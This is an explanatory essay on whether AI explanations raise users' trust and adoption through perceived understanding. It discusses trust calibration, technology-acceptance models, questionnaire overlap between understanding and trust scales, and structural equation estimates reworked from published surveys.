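# Perceived understanding as the link between AI explanations, trust and adoption

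## How explanations are supposed to lead to trust and use

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops explanations of why an AI system gave an output, or of how the system works in general. The field exists because many of the best-performing models learn their rules from data, and users cannot look those rules up. Developers first built XAI methods to find faults in their own models. Managers, auditors and other staff who did not build the model now read the explanations too, and organisations hope that these readers will understand the system, trust it and use it.

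Researchers usually describe the hoped-for effect of explanations as a chain. An explanation makes people feel that they understand the system, this feeling makes them trust it, trust makes them willing to use it, and willingness leads to actual use.

### The chain in a loan office

In a hypothetical case, a loan officer uses a model that estimates whether applicants will repay, and it flags a man applying for a van loan. Until last month, the officer saw only the flag. Now a panel beside it lists the factors behind the score: two missed card payments, a short credit history and high debt relative to his income.

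She reads the panel and thinks she sees why the model flagged him. On a questionnaire, she would agree that she understands how the system reaches its results. That self-rating is her *perceived understanding*, which some papers call "subjective" or "cognitive" understanding. She also feels more comfortable relying on the flag, which reflects her *trust*. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that most later work cites, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. She tells her manager that she would like to keep the tool, which is an *intention to use*. Her still opening it for every application six months later is *adoption*.

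The usual view is that explanations raise perceived understanding by giving people information for their mental model of a system, which is their internal picture of how it operates (Rehman, 2026, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*). But that information can be too hard to use. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, describe a common type of chart that shows the importance, direction and size of each factor, and the density of the data, all at once. They expect a plain-language text beside such a chart to help, but note the risk that more information will overload the reader.

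There are several arguments that perceived understanding leads to trust. One is that explanations reduce uncertainty. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of transparency and trust on intelligent system acceptance*, compare the user and the system to a principal and an agent, the economist's terms for someone who delegates a task and the party who carries it out. Delegation feels risky because the user cannot see how the system decides, and an explanation provides some of that missing information. It also helps the user anticipate what the system will do. An officer who thinks she knows what moves the score can guess what will happen with the next applicant, and Rehman argues that such a user is better placed to judge where the system is strong or weak.

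A slightly different argument is that explanations build trust by making a system seem open. Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what it does), process (how it does it, which includes openness) and purpose (why someone built it). A list of reasons on the screen suggests that the bank has nothing to hide. That could reassure even an officer who never reads the list, so openness may raise trust without improving understanding.

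Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms *and* the algorithms seem capable of doing the job. If the panel had shown that the model relied mostly on the applicant's postcode, the officer would have understood the system better and, with good reason, trusted it less. Truss and colleagues accept that an explanation can lower trust when it exposes high uncertainty or a reliance on spurious correlations. Atf and Lewis, who reviewed work on explainability and trust, report that numerous studies found no effect on trust or even a decrease, although much of the literature assumes that explanations build it. Whether better understanding raises or lowers trust should therefore depend on what people learn about the system. If explanations raised trust by the same amount for good and bad models, that would count against the idea that understanding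 caused the increase.

Lee and See take the last steps from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs inform attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour when circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this scheme, so it comes between what the officer believes about the tool and what she intends to do with it, and circumstances may still keep her from acting on that intention.

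### Technology acceptance: getting people to use the system

Two research traditions meet in this chain, and they disagree about what a good outcome is.

Technology acceptance research developed around workplace software that people had but did not use. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) hoped to help managers reduce "the problem of underutilized computer technology". *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) introduced the best-known model from this research, the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM). In TAM, two beliefs influence a person's intention to use a system, and that intention predicts use. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take no effort. Davis found that perceived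 usefulness was more closely tied to use than perceived ease of use was.

Rival models multiplied, and Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, merged eight of them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. In UTAUT, three things shape intention:

- performance expectancy, which is close to Davis's usefulness
- effort expectancy, which is close to his ease of use
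- social influence, the sense that people who matter think one should use the system

Intention and "facilitating conditions", such as technical support, then drive use. The strength of these links depends on age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary. With all these factors included, the model accounted for about 70 percent of the variance in intention.

Use was harder to predict. In regressions by Venkatesh and colleagues, people's earlier intentions and their sense of control over using the system explained between 35 and 39 percent of the variance in use. That is respectable for behavioural research, but a study that measures only stated intention still leaves much about adoption unexplained.

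Neither model originally included trust or an understanding of how a system reaches its outputs. Researchers including Wanner and colleagues have since added trust and transparency to UTAUT. The closest concept in the original UTAUT is effort expectancy, which covers whether a system feels clear to operate. The loan officer could find the system clear to operate and still not know where the score comes from. Venkatesh and colleagues also found that effort expectancy affected intention just after training but stopped mattering as people gained experience. The effect of perceived understanding of an AI system might fade in the same way, but testing this would require measuring each participant more than once.

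The outcome in these models is intention to use a system or actual use, and more of either counts as success. Venkatesh and colleagues offer UTAUT to managers as a way to design training or marketing for reluctant users. They acknowledge that people often assume use brings good results, but "this remains to be tested".

The assumption that more trust helps is fair in some settings. Wanner and colleagues discuss algorithm aversion, where people refuse a system that outperforms their human colleagues. If the loan model is better than the officers and they ignore it, the bank loses money and turns down some applicants who would have repaid.

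### Trust in automation: matching trust to the system

Automation researchers call inappropriate reliance on automation *misuse* and the rejection of useful automation *disuse*. Lee and See begin with two accidents that illustrate misuse. In one, pilots trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and did not take manual control as it flew the plane into a crash. In the other, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. As an example of disuse, Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit.

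In both the accidents and the paper mills, people's trust did not match what the system could do. *Trust calibration* is the correspondence between the two. Lee and See graph it with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse.

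If a person's trust rises but the system doesn't change, she moves straight up this graph. That brings her closer to the diagonal if she started below it, and further away if she started above it. Nobody can therefore tell whether a half-point gain on a questionnaire is an improvement or a new hazard without knowing how good the system is. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

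They add that an overall level of trust is too coarse a measure. Trust should also have *resolution*, meaning that it changes noticeably when capability does, and *specificity*, meaning that it attaches to particular functions or situations. Say the loan model does well with salaried applicants and badly with the self-employed. A useful explanation might lead the officer to trust it more for salaried applicants and less for the self-employed, and her average trust might not change. Someone who measured only the average would conclude that the explanation had failed.

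Lee and See recommend simpler algorithms and displays that show how the automation works in terms its operators can follow. But they also see trust as something people rely on when a complete understanding is impractical, and they cite evidence that it responds to things with no obvious link to capability. For example, a balanced layout and cool colours can raise trust in a web page, and pilots became more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. An explanation panel is also a display, so part of its effect on trust may come from its appearance.

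### Mediation: paths a, b, c and c′

Explanations are supposed to raise trust by raising perceived understanding. In this account, perceived understanding is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause (the explanation) produces its effect (trust).

The standard diagram is a triangle with "explanation" at the bottom left, "trust" at the bottom right and "perceived understanding" at the top. Arrow *a* runs from explanation to perceived understanding, and arrow *b* runs from perceived understanding to trust. A third arrow, *c′* ("c prime"), runs directly from explanation to trust. The letter *c* stands for the total effect of explanation on trust through both routes.

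In a hypothetical example, a bank shows the panel to a random half of its officers and asks all of them to rate their understanding and trust on five-point scales.

- Officers with the panel rate their understanding 0.5 points higher, so *a* is 0.5.
- Between officers in the same group, each extra point of understanding goes with 0.4 points more trust, so *b* is 0.4.
- Officers with the panel report 0.3 points more trust overall, so *c* is 0.3.

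The *indirect effect*, the part that passes through the mediator, is *a* times *b*, or 0.2. The *direct effect*, c′, is the remaining 0.1. In ordinary linear regressions on the same people, the two add up to the total effect, so c = c′ + a × b.

"Direct" is slightly misleading because it covers every route that does not go through the mediator, such as the signal of openness or the look of the panel. Truss and colleagues write in their hypotheses that if perceived understanding mediates most of the effect, the explanations may be working through comprehension, and if it mediates only part, other routes are probably involved. They caution that they neither manipulate perceived understanding nor test people's mental models objectively.

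Researchers can also extend the chain by multiplying in another factor. If each additional point of trust is associated with an additional half point of intention to use, the panel raises intention along this route by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1 points. Effects tend to shrink with each step toward adoption, even when every link in the chain is present.

### Feeling and knowing, trusting and relying

Paths *a* and *b* both run through the officer's own rating of her understanding. That rating is different from *demonstrated understanding*, which is what a person can show they know about the system, for instance by predicting its output on a new case. Suppose someone asks the officer what the model would do with the same applicant if he had never missed a payment. She is confident that the flag would disappear, but it stays because his debts alone are enough to trigger it. Her perceived understanding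 was high, but her prediction was wrong. This can happen even if the panel contained no careless error. Atf and Lewis point out that an explanation often comes from a second model that approximates the original, and it may not reflect the original's actual computations even where the two models' predictions agree. Conversely, a colleague who has handled a thousand flags might predict them well and still say that he has no idea how the system works.

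Trust differs from *reliance*, which is acting on the system's advice in a given decision. A bank officer with a long queue may trust the model but still decide by herself because she doesn't have time to open the tool. Lee and See give lack of time as one reason why trust may not lead to reliance, and operators' confidence in their own skill as another. An officer can also rely on a model she doesn't trust, for example if the bank orders its staff to decline every application the model flags.

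*Appropriate reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so more reliance is not better in itself. Rehman notes that badly calibrated trust can also produce high reliance.

Suppose the bank finds that trust rose after it introduced the panel, and that perceived understanding accounts for most of the gain. Acceptance researchers would normally count this as a success, but on Lee and See's account it is too early to say. If the officers can also show that they understand the model better, they may be more likely to notice a wrong flag. If they cannot, the panel has made them more willing to follow the model without making them better at telling when they shouldn't.

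## Choosing measures of perceived understanding that do not already measure trust

To test whether perceived understanding leads to trust, a researcher needs a questionnaire for each, and the two have to measure different things. If some of the understanding questions are about trust, or vice versa, path *b* will tend to come out positive even if understanding has no effect on trust. Several well-known scales overlap in this way. The overlap isn't clear from their names, so anyone judging a study has to read the *items*, the individual statements that people rate.

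### Understanding counted as part of trust

The overlap is clearest in the Human-Computer Trust scale, which Madsen and Gregor published in 2000 for users of computerised decision aids. They asked what experienced computer users associated with trusting a computer, and refined the resulting factors into 25 items in five groups: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. A fifth of the total trust score therefore comes from the user's sense of understanding.

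*Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"*, a 2020 collection of trust questionnaires, reprints the items. To score high on understandability, a user has to agree that she:

- knows what will happen the next time she uses the system, because she understands how it behaves
- understands how the system will help her with her decisions
- knows how to use the system to make decisions, although she may not know exactly how it works
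- finds it easy to follow what the system does
- recognises what to do to get the advice she needs next time

Some of these items have little to do with how a system reaches its outputs. A loan officer who says she can use the tool without knowing exactly how it works gets a higher understandability score for that answer. Knowing how to get the advice one needs is closer to effort expectancy, the UTAUT belief that a system is easy to use.

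Madsen and Gregor define trust as the extent to which a user is confident in a decision aid's recommendations and willing to act on them, without mentioning understanding. Their scale includes understandability because users associated it with trust, possibly because understanding a system makes them trust it, which is the claim being tested. A researcher could defend the scale by arguing that confidence without any understanding of the system is faith rather than trust, but could not then present "understanding predicts trust" as a discovery.

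The artefact can be large. Suppose the five groups of items were uncorrelated and each group's score had variance σ². The total would then have variance 5σ², and the covariance of any one group with the total would be that group's own variance, σ². The correlation between understandability and the total would therefore be σ² / (σ × √5σ) = 1/√5, or about 0.45. Many survey researchers would welcome a correlation of that size, but this one would arise only because the total includes the understandability items.

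The obvious fix is to leave the understandability items out of the trust score. This may weaken the score only slightly, since Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short profile of the scale, describes the scale's affective components as the strongest indicators of trust. The profile also notes that the scale has not been fully validated.

Some overlap remains even without those items. The technical competence items include "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions," which an officer can hardly judge without some idea of what the methods are. A panel listing the factors behind a score might change her answer without making her more willing to act on the score.

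The Trust in Automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) is a better choice for measuring trust because it overlaps less with perceived understanding. Its twelve items cover such things as whether the system is dependable and whether the user is suspicious of it. None is about how the system works, though "I am familiar with the system" comes close. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on a range of AI applications in two studies and judged it valid and reliable. They report that no one had validated it comprehensively before.

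Körber's more recent Trust in Automation questionnaire has a subscale called Understanding/Predictability and separate items for trust, so a researcher can use the subscale as the mediator and the trust items as the outcome. But the subscale measures both whether users understood why things happened and whether they can tell what the system will do next. A bank employee who can predict the flags but not explain them would get a middling score, and so would a colleague who understands the reasons but finds the model erratic.

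### What the respondent is rating

Even when no item mentions trust, the name of a scale can mislead readers about what people rated.

Wanner and colleagues' extended UTAUT model includes a construct called "system transparency". They first define it as the system's ability to explain and reveal its decision rationale by visual means, which would be a property of the system. Later they write that it measures the user's understanding of that rationale, and their items match this second definition. They began with seven candidate items, five from Madsen and Gregor's scale and two from a 2008 study by Cramer and colleagues. They and ten maintenance experts cut these to three, only one of them from Madsen and Gregor. All three begin "I would understand" and concern how the system will assist with decisions, why it provided its decision and what it bases that decision on.

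Wanner and colleagues showed the experts four maintenance dashboards, then used only the one with the best-rated explanations in the survey. Because every respondent saw the same dashboard, differences in "system transparency" reflect how well each person expected to understand it. The survey therefore does not show that making a system more transparent raises trust, though a manager might conclude this from the measure's name. Respondents could report only expectations because they were imagining a workplace scenario and had not used the system.

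The explanation satisfaction scale has a similar gap between its definition and its items. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process being explained. This is nearly a definition of perceived understanding, but the nine trial items are about the explanation, including whether the user understands it and finds it satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete and useful. The loan officer could find the list of factors clear and complete and still not see how the model combines them into a score. Her answers would better reflect *perceived explainability*, a person's rating of how well the system explains itself.

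Rehman measured explainability and understanding separately in a survey of AI users. The two correlated at 0.518, so many people could think a system explains itself well without feeling that they understand it.

This scale also partly measures trust. One trial item states that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the system and when not to, and Hoffman (2019), in a set of slides, lists "Instills Trust" among the judgements that make up explanation satisfaction. Another trial item concerns whether the explanation shows how accurate the system is. If the bank printed "92 percent accurate" under the panel, officers would have reason to agree with that item and to trust the model, without learning anything about how it works. Both items make sense in an overall evaluation of an explanation, but they don't belong in a mediator meant to predict trust.

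Truss and colleagues, whose experiment added written explanations to charts of model behaviour, avoid most of these problems by using one statement, "I understand how the model works." Their trust item shares little of that wording because it is about the model's prediction, but this also means the two items have different targets. In four of the seven scenarios, the chart explained a single prediction, such as why a model had rejected a particular circuit board. A participant might understand why the model rejected that board without knowing how it would treat the next one. Some participants in that position will agree that they understand how "the model" works and others won't, depending on how they read the statement.

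### Two tests of whether scales are distinct

Reading the items reveals overlap in content. Researchers also check for overlap in people's answers, looking for *discriminant validity*, which is evidence that two scales measure different things. The term is sometimes used more loosely, which can confuse readers. Hoffman and colleagues report a test of "discriminant validity" in which eight volunteers used the satisfaction scale to rate good and bad explanations, with average scores of 42.75 and 30.00 respectively. This is some evidence, from very few people, that the scale can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one, but it doesn't show whether satisfaction is distinct from trust.

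Rehman's survey shows how the usual tests work. In it, 342 AI users in South Korea each rated an AI system of their choice on eight constructs, including understanding and trust, with three items per construct.

The *Fornell-Larcker criterion* starts from the items' loadings. A loading, written λ, is the correlation between an item and the overall score for its construct, and its square is the share of the item's variance that goes with that score. The average of the squared loadings is the *average variance extracted*, or AVE. For a scale with k items:

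AVE = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²) / k

Rehman's understanding items have loadings of 0.917, 0.909 and 0.921. Their squares are 0.841, 0.826 and 0.848, which average 0.838 (Rehman reports 0.839, a difference due to rounding). The trust items load at 0.913, 0.918 and 0.915, for an AVE of 0.838. Two constructs pass if the square root of each AVE is larger than the correlation r between them:

√AVE(understanding) > r and √AVE(trust) > r

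The square roots are 0.916 and 0.915, both well above the correlation of 0.582, so understanding and trust pass the test easily. In squared terms, the understanding score shares on average about 84 percent of its variance with its own items, and about 34 percent with the trust score.

This test is lenient when a scale's items closely resemble each other. Three near-copies of one question will have loadings close to 1, so the scale will fail only if its correlation with another scale is also close to 1. A one-item scale like that of Truss and colleagues passes automatically because its AVE is 1 by definition.

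The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio*, or HTMT, compares correlations between items. The top of the fraction is the average correlation between items from different scales, and the bottom is the typical correlation between items from the same scale:

HTMT = mean r(understanding items with trust items) / √[mean r(among understanding items) × mean r(among trust items)]

With three items per scale, nine pairs of items cross from one scale to the other, and each scale has three pairs of its own. Rehman reports a ratio of 0.643. The size of the correlations behind it follows from Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a scale's items hang together, which was 0.904 for understanding and 0.903 for trust. If k items are about equally variable, an alpha of α implies an average correlation among them of α / (k − (k − 1)α). For understanding, this is 0.904 / (3 − 2 × 0.904), or about 0.76, and for trust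 it is also about 0.76. A ratio of 0.643 then means that an understanding item and a trust item correlate at about 0.49 on average:

0.49 / √(0.76 × 0.76) ≈ 0.64

Many older papers don't report HTMT, but a reader can approximate it by dividing the correlation between the two scores by the square root of the product of their alphas. Here that gives 0.582 / √(0.904 × 0.903), or 0.644, almost exactly the reported figure. HTMT is roughly the correlation the two scores would have if the questionnaires contained no random error, so if it were 1, nobody could use the answers to tell the two scales apart.

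Rehman uses a fairly strict limit of 0.85. The ratio for understanding and trust is well below it, and so is the upper end of the confidence interval for every pair of constructs in the survey. Trust overlaps more with perceived accuracy (a ratio of 0.728) and with respondents' own sense that their trust is well calibrated (0.713) than with understanding.

So Rehman's respondents distinguished between understanding their system and trusting it. Some felt they understood it but didn't much trust it, or trusted it without feeling they understood it well. This answers the simplest objection to a path from understanding to trust, which is that all six items measure the same thing.

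Passing both tests doesn't settle whether understanding is part of trust. In the arithmetic example with Madsen and Gregor's scale, the five groups of items were uncorrelated. Any two of them would pass both tests, but understandability would still correlate at 0.45 with the total score because the total includes it. Researchers can detect this overlap only by reading the items and the definitions.

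Passing these tests also does not show that either scale tracks knowledge, because both formulas use only people's answers about themselves. If all 342 respondents had been wrong about how their systems work but had given the same answers, the loadings, the correlation and the ratio would be the same. Rehman states that the understanding scale does not measure demonstrated comprehension and that users may overestimate what they understand.

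The tests can also miss a habit of agreeing with everything. Rehman worded all the items in the same direction, so a respondent who tends to tick "agree" scores high on both understanding and trust. This habit raises the correlations in both the numerator and the denominator of the HTMT ratio, so the ratio may stay under 0.85 even though the correlation between the two scores is inflated. This is one form of *common method variance*, the correlation that arises because the same person answered every item on the same questionnaire.

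### Writing and ordering the questions

The safest items for measuring the mediator cover only how the system produces its outputs. Words such as "trust", "rely", "confident", "accurate" and "useful" belong in other measures, as do statements about knowing how to operate the system. At least one item could be worded negatively, for example "I often can't tell why the model flags an applicant", to catch people who agree with everything. Negative items need testing first, because the only one in Hoffman and colleagues' trial list, about irrelevant details, confused many of the 35 people who reviewed the items.

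A pilot study can catch worse problems. When Wanner and colleagues tested their questionnaire on 60 maintenance professionals, the items for one of their trust constructs had an alpha of 0.23, far below the usual minimum of 0.7. After they revised the questionnaire, alpha was 0.85 in the main study. Rehman wrote new items without a pilot or an expert review, and gave the questionnaire in English to a sample recruited in South Korea. The items were highly consistent with one another, but high loadings cannot show that people understood the wording as Rehman intended.

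The target of the question matters as much as its wording. The loan officer might rate any of these:

| Target | Possible item | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| This output | "I understand why the model flagged this applicant." | After an explanation of a single case |
| This model | "I understand how the model weighs applicants' details." | After an explanation of the model in general |
| AI in general | "I understand how AI systems learn from data." | As background information about the person |

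An explanation of one loan decision is unlikely to teach the officer much about AI in general, so understanding of AI in general makes a poor mediator. Rehman's scale for general AI literacy correlated at only 0.377 with understanding of the particular system, which suggests that the two also differ in practice. The trust question needs a target too, ideally the same one as the understanding question. If an officer rates her understanding of the model and her trust in one prediction, a weak link between the ratings could mean only that she was thinking about different things.

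How many items to use depends partly on how often people have to answer them. Several items allow a researcher to estimate reliability and compute HTMT, and they average out some random error. Random error in the mediator usually makes path *b* look smaller and moves part of the effect into the direct path, c′, so a study with a single item may understate the role of perceived understanding. But answering many items can bore participants, who then give worse answers. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, participants rated seven scenarios twice, with one item each for understanding and trust, so they gave 28 answers. Three items each would have required 84.

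Truss and colleagues check how consistent each rating is across the seven scenarios. This is useful, but someone who generally feels clever will also give consistent ratings. One compromise is to ask a single question after each case and give the full scale at the end. Hoffman and colleagues similarly recommend measuring trust with selected items after individual trials and the full scale partway through and at the end.

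Researchers should measure understanding before trust, preferably straight after the explanation and before the person uses the system to make a decision. If the officer first says that she trusts the model, she may then rate her understanding highly to justify herself. Her trust would then be raising her reported understanding, which is the reverse of the effect the researcher has in mind. Measuring trust later is at least consistent with the claim that understanding comes first.

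Asking about understanding first can change how people answer the trust question. An officer who has admitted that she doesn't understand the model may lower her trust rating to be consistent, even if she would otherwise have trusted the model without thinking about it. Putting some cases or an unrelated task between the two questions should help. A researcher can also leave out the understanding question for a random part of the sample. If those people report about the same trust as everyone else, asking about understanding probably did not shift the average. If they don't, the questionnaire is producing some of the effect.

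## Reading the survey models that link explanation, understanding, trust and intention to use

Once researchers have a scale for each construct, they usually give all the scales to one group of people in one sitting and fit a *structural equation model* to the answers. This is a set of regressions, estimated together, among constructs that each have several questionnaire items. Much of the evidence that perceived understanding links explanations to trust comes from such models. Researchers use theory to choose the arrows in a model's diagram, such as one from explainability to understanding and another from understanding to trust. They use the data only to estimate the numbers on the arrows, even though the diagram looks like a map of causes.

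### How answers become path coefficients

The model has a measurement part, which links each construct to the survey items that measure it, and a structural part, which has one regression for every construct with an arrow pointing at it. Rehman's survey of 342 AI users is a convenient example because anyone can redo part of the analysis from the published correlations.

In Rehman's model, two arrows point at trust, one from perceived understanding and one from perceived accuracy. Understanding correlates with trust at 0.582, accuracy correlates with trust at 0.645, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.393. The path from understanding to trust is then:

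(0.582 − 0.393 × 0.645) / (1 − 0.393²) = 0.388

The subtraction removes the part of the association between perceived understanding and trust that comes from understanding's overlap with perceived accuracy. The result is in standard deviations. If two people find their systems equally accurate, the one whose understanding rating is one standard deviation higher tends to report 0.388 standard deviations more trust. The same calculation gives 0.492 for accuracy. Together, the two ratings account for 54.3 percent of the variance in trust.

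A path coefficient therefore depends on which other predictors of the same construct are in the model. Without accuracy as a predictor, the path from understanding would be the full 0.582.

Leaving an arrow out is also an assumption, because it fixes that path at zero. Rehman drew no arrow from explainability to trust, so the model has no direct effect, c′, and Rehman does not say whether the mediation is full or partial. Estimating roughly from the correlations, adding explainability as a third predictor of trust gives it a direct path of about 0.10 and lowers the path from understanding to about 0.35, so the model seems to leave out little. But if accuracy is then removed, the direct path from explainability rises to about 0.31, and understanding mediates only about two fifths of the association between explainability and trust.

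The difference arises because people who found their system explainable also tended to find it accurate (a correlation of 0.545). Perhaps good systems are both explainable and accurate. Or perhaps an explanation makes a system seem accurate, and people trust it for that reason. In that case perceived accuracy is a second mediator, though Rehman's diagram does not show it as one.

### Partial least squares and covariance-based estimation

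There are two common ways to fit these models. *Covariance-based* estimation treats each construct as an unobserved factor behind the answers to its items. Any set of path values implies a particular table of covariances among the items, and the software searches for the values whose implied table, Σ, comes closest to the observed table, S. With p items, the usual measure of distance is:

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

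F is zero when the tables match. In a model where explainability is related to trust only through understanding, for example, the correlation between explainability and trust must equal the product of their correlations with understanding, 0.518 × 0.582, or 0.30. Rehman observed 0.527, so this simple model would fit badly. Adding accuracy to the model raises the implied correlation to about 0.47. Fit indices summarise the gaps between implied and observed correlations over the whole table.

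*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) reports a model fitted with covariance-based software to answers from 3,915 people in the Netherlands. Two fit indices met the cut-offs the researchers cite. The root mean square error of approximation was 0.074 (at most 0.08), and the comparative fit index was 0.911 (at least 0.90). The chi-square test rejected the model, but they discount this because the test picks up trivial discrepancies in large samples. They had also improved the fit with *modification indices*, which estimate how much adding a particular link would improve the fit. Links added this way may reflect chance patterns in one sample, so the final fit is less impressive than the same fit would be for an unadjusted model.

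*Partial least squares* (PLS) instead gives each person a score on each construct, a weighted sum of that person's answers, and then runs ordinary regressions among the scores. The software starts with provisional weights, increases the weights of items that correlate strongly with the neighbouring constructs, recomputes the scores, and repeats this until the weights stabilise. The aim is to explain variance in the outcomes rather than reproduce the whole table. PLS works well with many constructs and modest samples, which may be why Wanner and colleagues, Rehman and several others chose it.

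PLS scores still contain random error, which covariance-based estimation separates out when each construct has several items. This error has a fairly small effect in Rehman's data. Replacing the ordinary correlations in the formula above with heterotrait-monotrait ratios, which approximate error-free correlations, raises the path from understanding to trust from 0.39 to about 0.40 and the path from accuracy from 0.49 to about 0.55.

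PLS studies also vary in what they report about model fit. *(AI peers) are people learning from the same standpoint* (2025), a study of learners' intention to adopt AI characters, omits fit as unsuitable for PLS and relies on reliability and validity checks. Rehman reports a standardised root mean square residual, the typical gap between observed and model-implied correlations, of 0.048, which is below the usual limit of 0.08.

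A model's good fit to the data cannot establish the direction of causation. A chain from explainability to understanding to trust implies a correlation of 0.30 between explainability and trust, and the reversed chain, from trust to understanding to explainability, implies the same correlation.

### An interval for the indirect effect

In Rehman's model, the path coefficient is 0.349 from explainability to understanding and 0.388 from understanding to trust. Multiplying them gives 0.135, the indirect effect of explainability on trust through understanding. The textbook confidence interval for how much this figure might vary between samples assumes a normal distribution, but the product of two estimates often has a skewed one.

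*Bootstrapping* avoids the assumption. The software draws a new sample of 342 from the 342 respondents at random with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then estimates both paths in the new sample and multiplies them. Rehman repeated this 5,000 times. The interval is the range of the middle 95 percent of the 5,000 products, from 0.087 to 0.191. It extends slightly further above 0.135 than below it. Because the interval excludes zero, Rehman counts the indirect effect as significant.

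The interval accounts only for chance variation in who answered. Every resample reuses the same completed questionnaires, so anything about the questionnaire that inflated the correlations would inflate them in all 5,000 resamples.

### Shin's model and the maintenance survey

*The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (Shin, 2021) presents an early acceptance model specifically for explainable AI, using news recommendation services. Shin distinguishes explainability from *causability*, the extent to which users can understand the explanations they receive. According to Shin, explaining why the system recommended certain articles builds trust, while causability gives users emotional confidence.

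Shin treats causability, the ability to follow an explanation, as an antecedent of explainability. Rehman, who cites Shin, puts explainability first and understanding second. The constructs are not identical, since understanding an explanation is different from understanding a system, but both orders are plausible. The loan officer might understand the model because its explanations are good, or she might say its explanations are good because she managed to follow the panel.

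Wanner and colleagues asked whether people would accept an AI system's advice at work. Respondents imagined running a production line for door and window handles. In the scenario, the bearings on a conveyor belt look fine, but a dashboard recommends switching the belt off immediately. After learning how reliable the system's recommendations were and that a wrong decision would be expensive, respondents rated their expectations of the system.

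The study's results mostly reflect the expectations of beginners, although its abstract describes the participants as maintenance experts. The pilot used maintenance professionals, but the main sample came from the online survey platform Prolific. Of the 240 people who finished the questionnaire, 160 passed the attention checks. Of those 160, 59 reported no experience in industrial maintenance and another 31 had less than a year. More than half had no experience with intelligent systems.

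In the table, "expected understanding" refers to what Wanner and colleagues call system transparency, because its items ask whether respondents would understand the system. They split trust into ability beliefs (the system is competent) and trust propensity (the respondent would tend to trust it).

| From | To | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected understanding | Ability beliefs | 0.610 |
| Expected understanding | Trust propensity | 0.017 (not significant) |
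| Ability beliefs | Trust propensity | 0.645 |
| Expected understanding | Performance expectancy | 0.346 |
| Expected understanding | Effort expectancy | 0.539 |
| Trust propensity | Performance expectancy | 0.386 |
| Trust propensity | Attitude to AI technology | 0.272 |
| Performance expectancy | Attitude to AI technology | 0.480 |
| Effort expectancy | Attitude to AI technology | 0.162 |
| Expected understanding | Intention to use | 0.152 (at the 10 percent level) |
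| Trust propensity | Intention to use | 0.029 (not significant) |
| Performance expectancy | Intention to use | 0.313 |
| Effort expectancy | Intention to use | −0.044 (not significant) |
| Attitude to AI technology | Intention to use | 0.348 |

The path from trust propensity to performance expectancy is 0.386 in the paper's diagram but 0.345 in its text. The diagram is right, because multiplying 0.386 by the path from ability beliefs to trust propensity (0.645) gives 0.249, the indirect effect the paper reports from ability beliefs to performance expectancy.

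People who expected to understand the system also expected it to be good at its job, and those who expected it to be good tended to trust it. Once the model includes beliefs about the system's ability, expected understanding has almost no direct link to trust. Trust in turn has almost no direct link to intention to use and matters only through attitude and expected performance.

Wanner and colleagues report a total indirect effect of understanding on intention to use of 0.278. The printed paths don't reproduce that total exactly, but they show roughly how it divides. The paths through trust add up to about 0.11, while those that go directly from understanding to expected performance, without involving trust, add up to about 0.17. So in this survey, trust was not the main link between feeling that one would understand the system and wanting to use it.

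Even that division depends on Wanner and colleagues' assumption that trust leads to performance expectancy. They acknowledge that some earlier researchers had performance expectancy leading to trust, which would divide the same correlations differently between the two.

The model accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in intention and 42.3 percent of the variance in trust propensity. Venkatesh and colleagues reported roughly 70 percent for intention with the original UTAUT, but the settings differ too much for a strict comparison.

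### From explainability to self-reported reliance

Rehman's chain is longer. It continues from trust to "trust calibration" and from there to reliance on AI, so the indirect effect shrinks with every step:

- explainability to understanding: 0.349
- on to trust: 0.349 × 0.388 = 0.135
- on to trust calibration: 0.135 × 0.631 = 0.085
- on to reliance: 0.085 × 0.600 = 0.051

The bootstrap interval for the last figure runs from 0.032 to 0.075, so the effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is tiny. Someone who rates a system's explainability one standard deviation higher would report 0.05 standard deviations more reliance through this chain, or roughly a twentieth of a point on the five-point scale. Explainability and reliance correlate at 0.221, so the chain accounts for less than a quarter of that modest association.

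The "trust calibration" step is the weakest part of the chain. Measuring calibration in Lee and See's sense requires evidence about what the system can do, but Rehman asked only whether users *believed* that their trust matched its performance. A person who trusts a bad system completely could agree with every item. The strong path from trust to calibration (0.631) may therefore mean only that people who trust a system also trust their own judgement of it, as Rehman also suggests. One calibration item states that the respondent relies on the system appropriately, which overlaps with the next construct, reliance. Skipping calibration and using the correlation between trust and reliance (0.422) changes the result little, giving 0.135 × 0.422 = 0.057.

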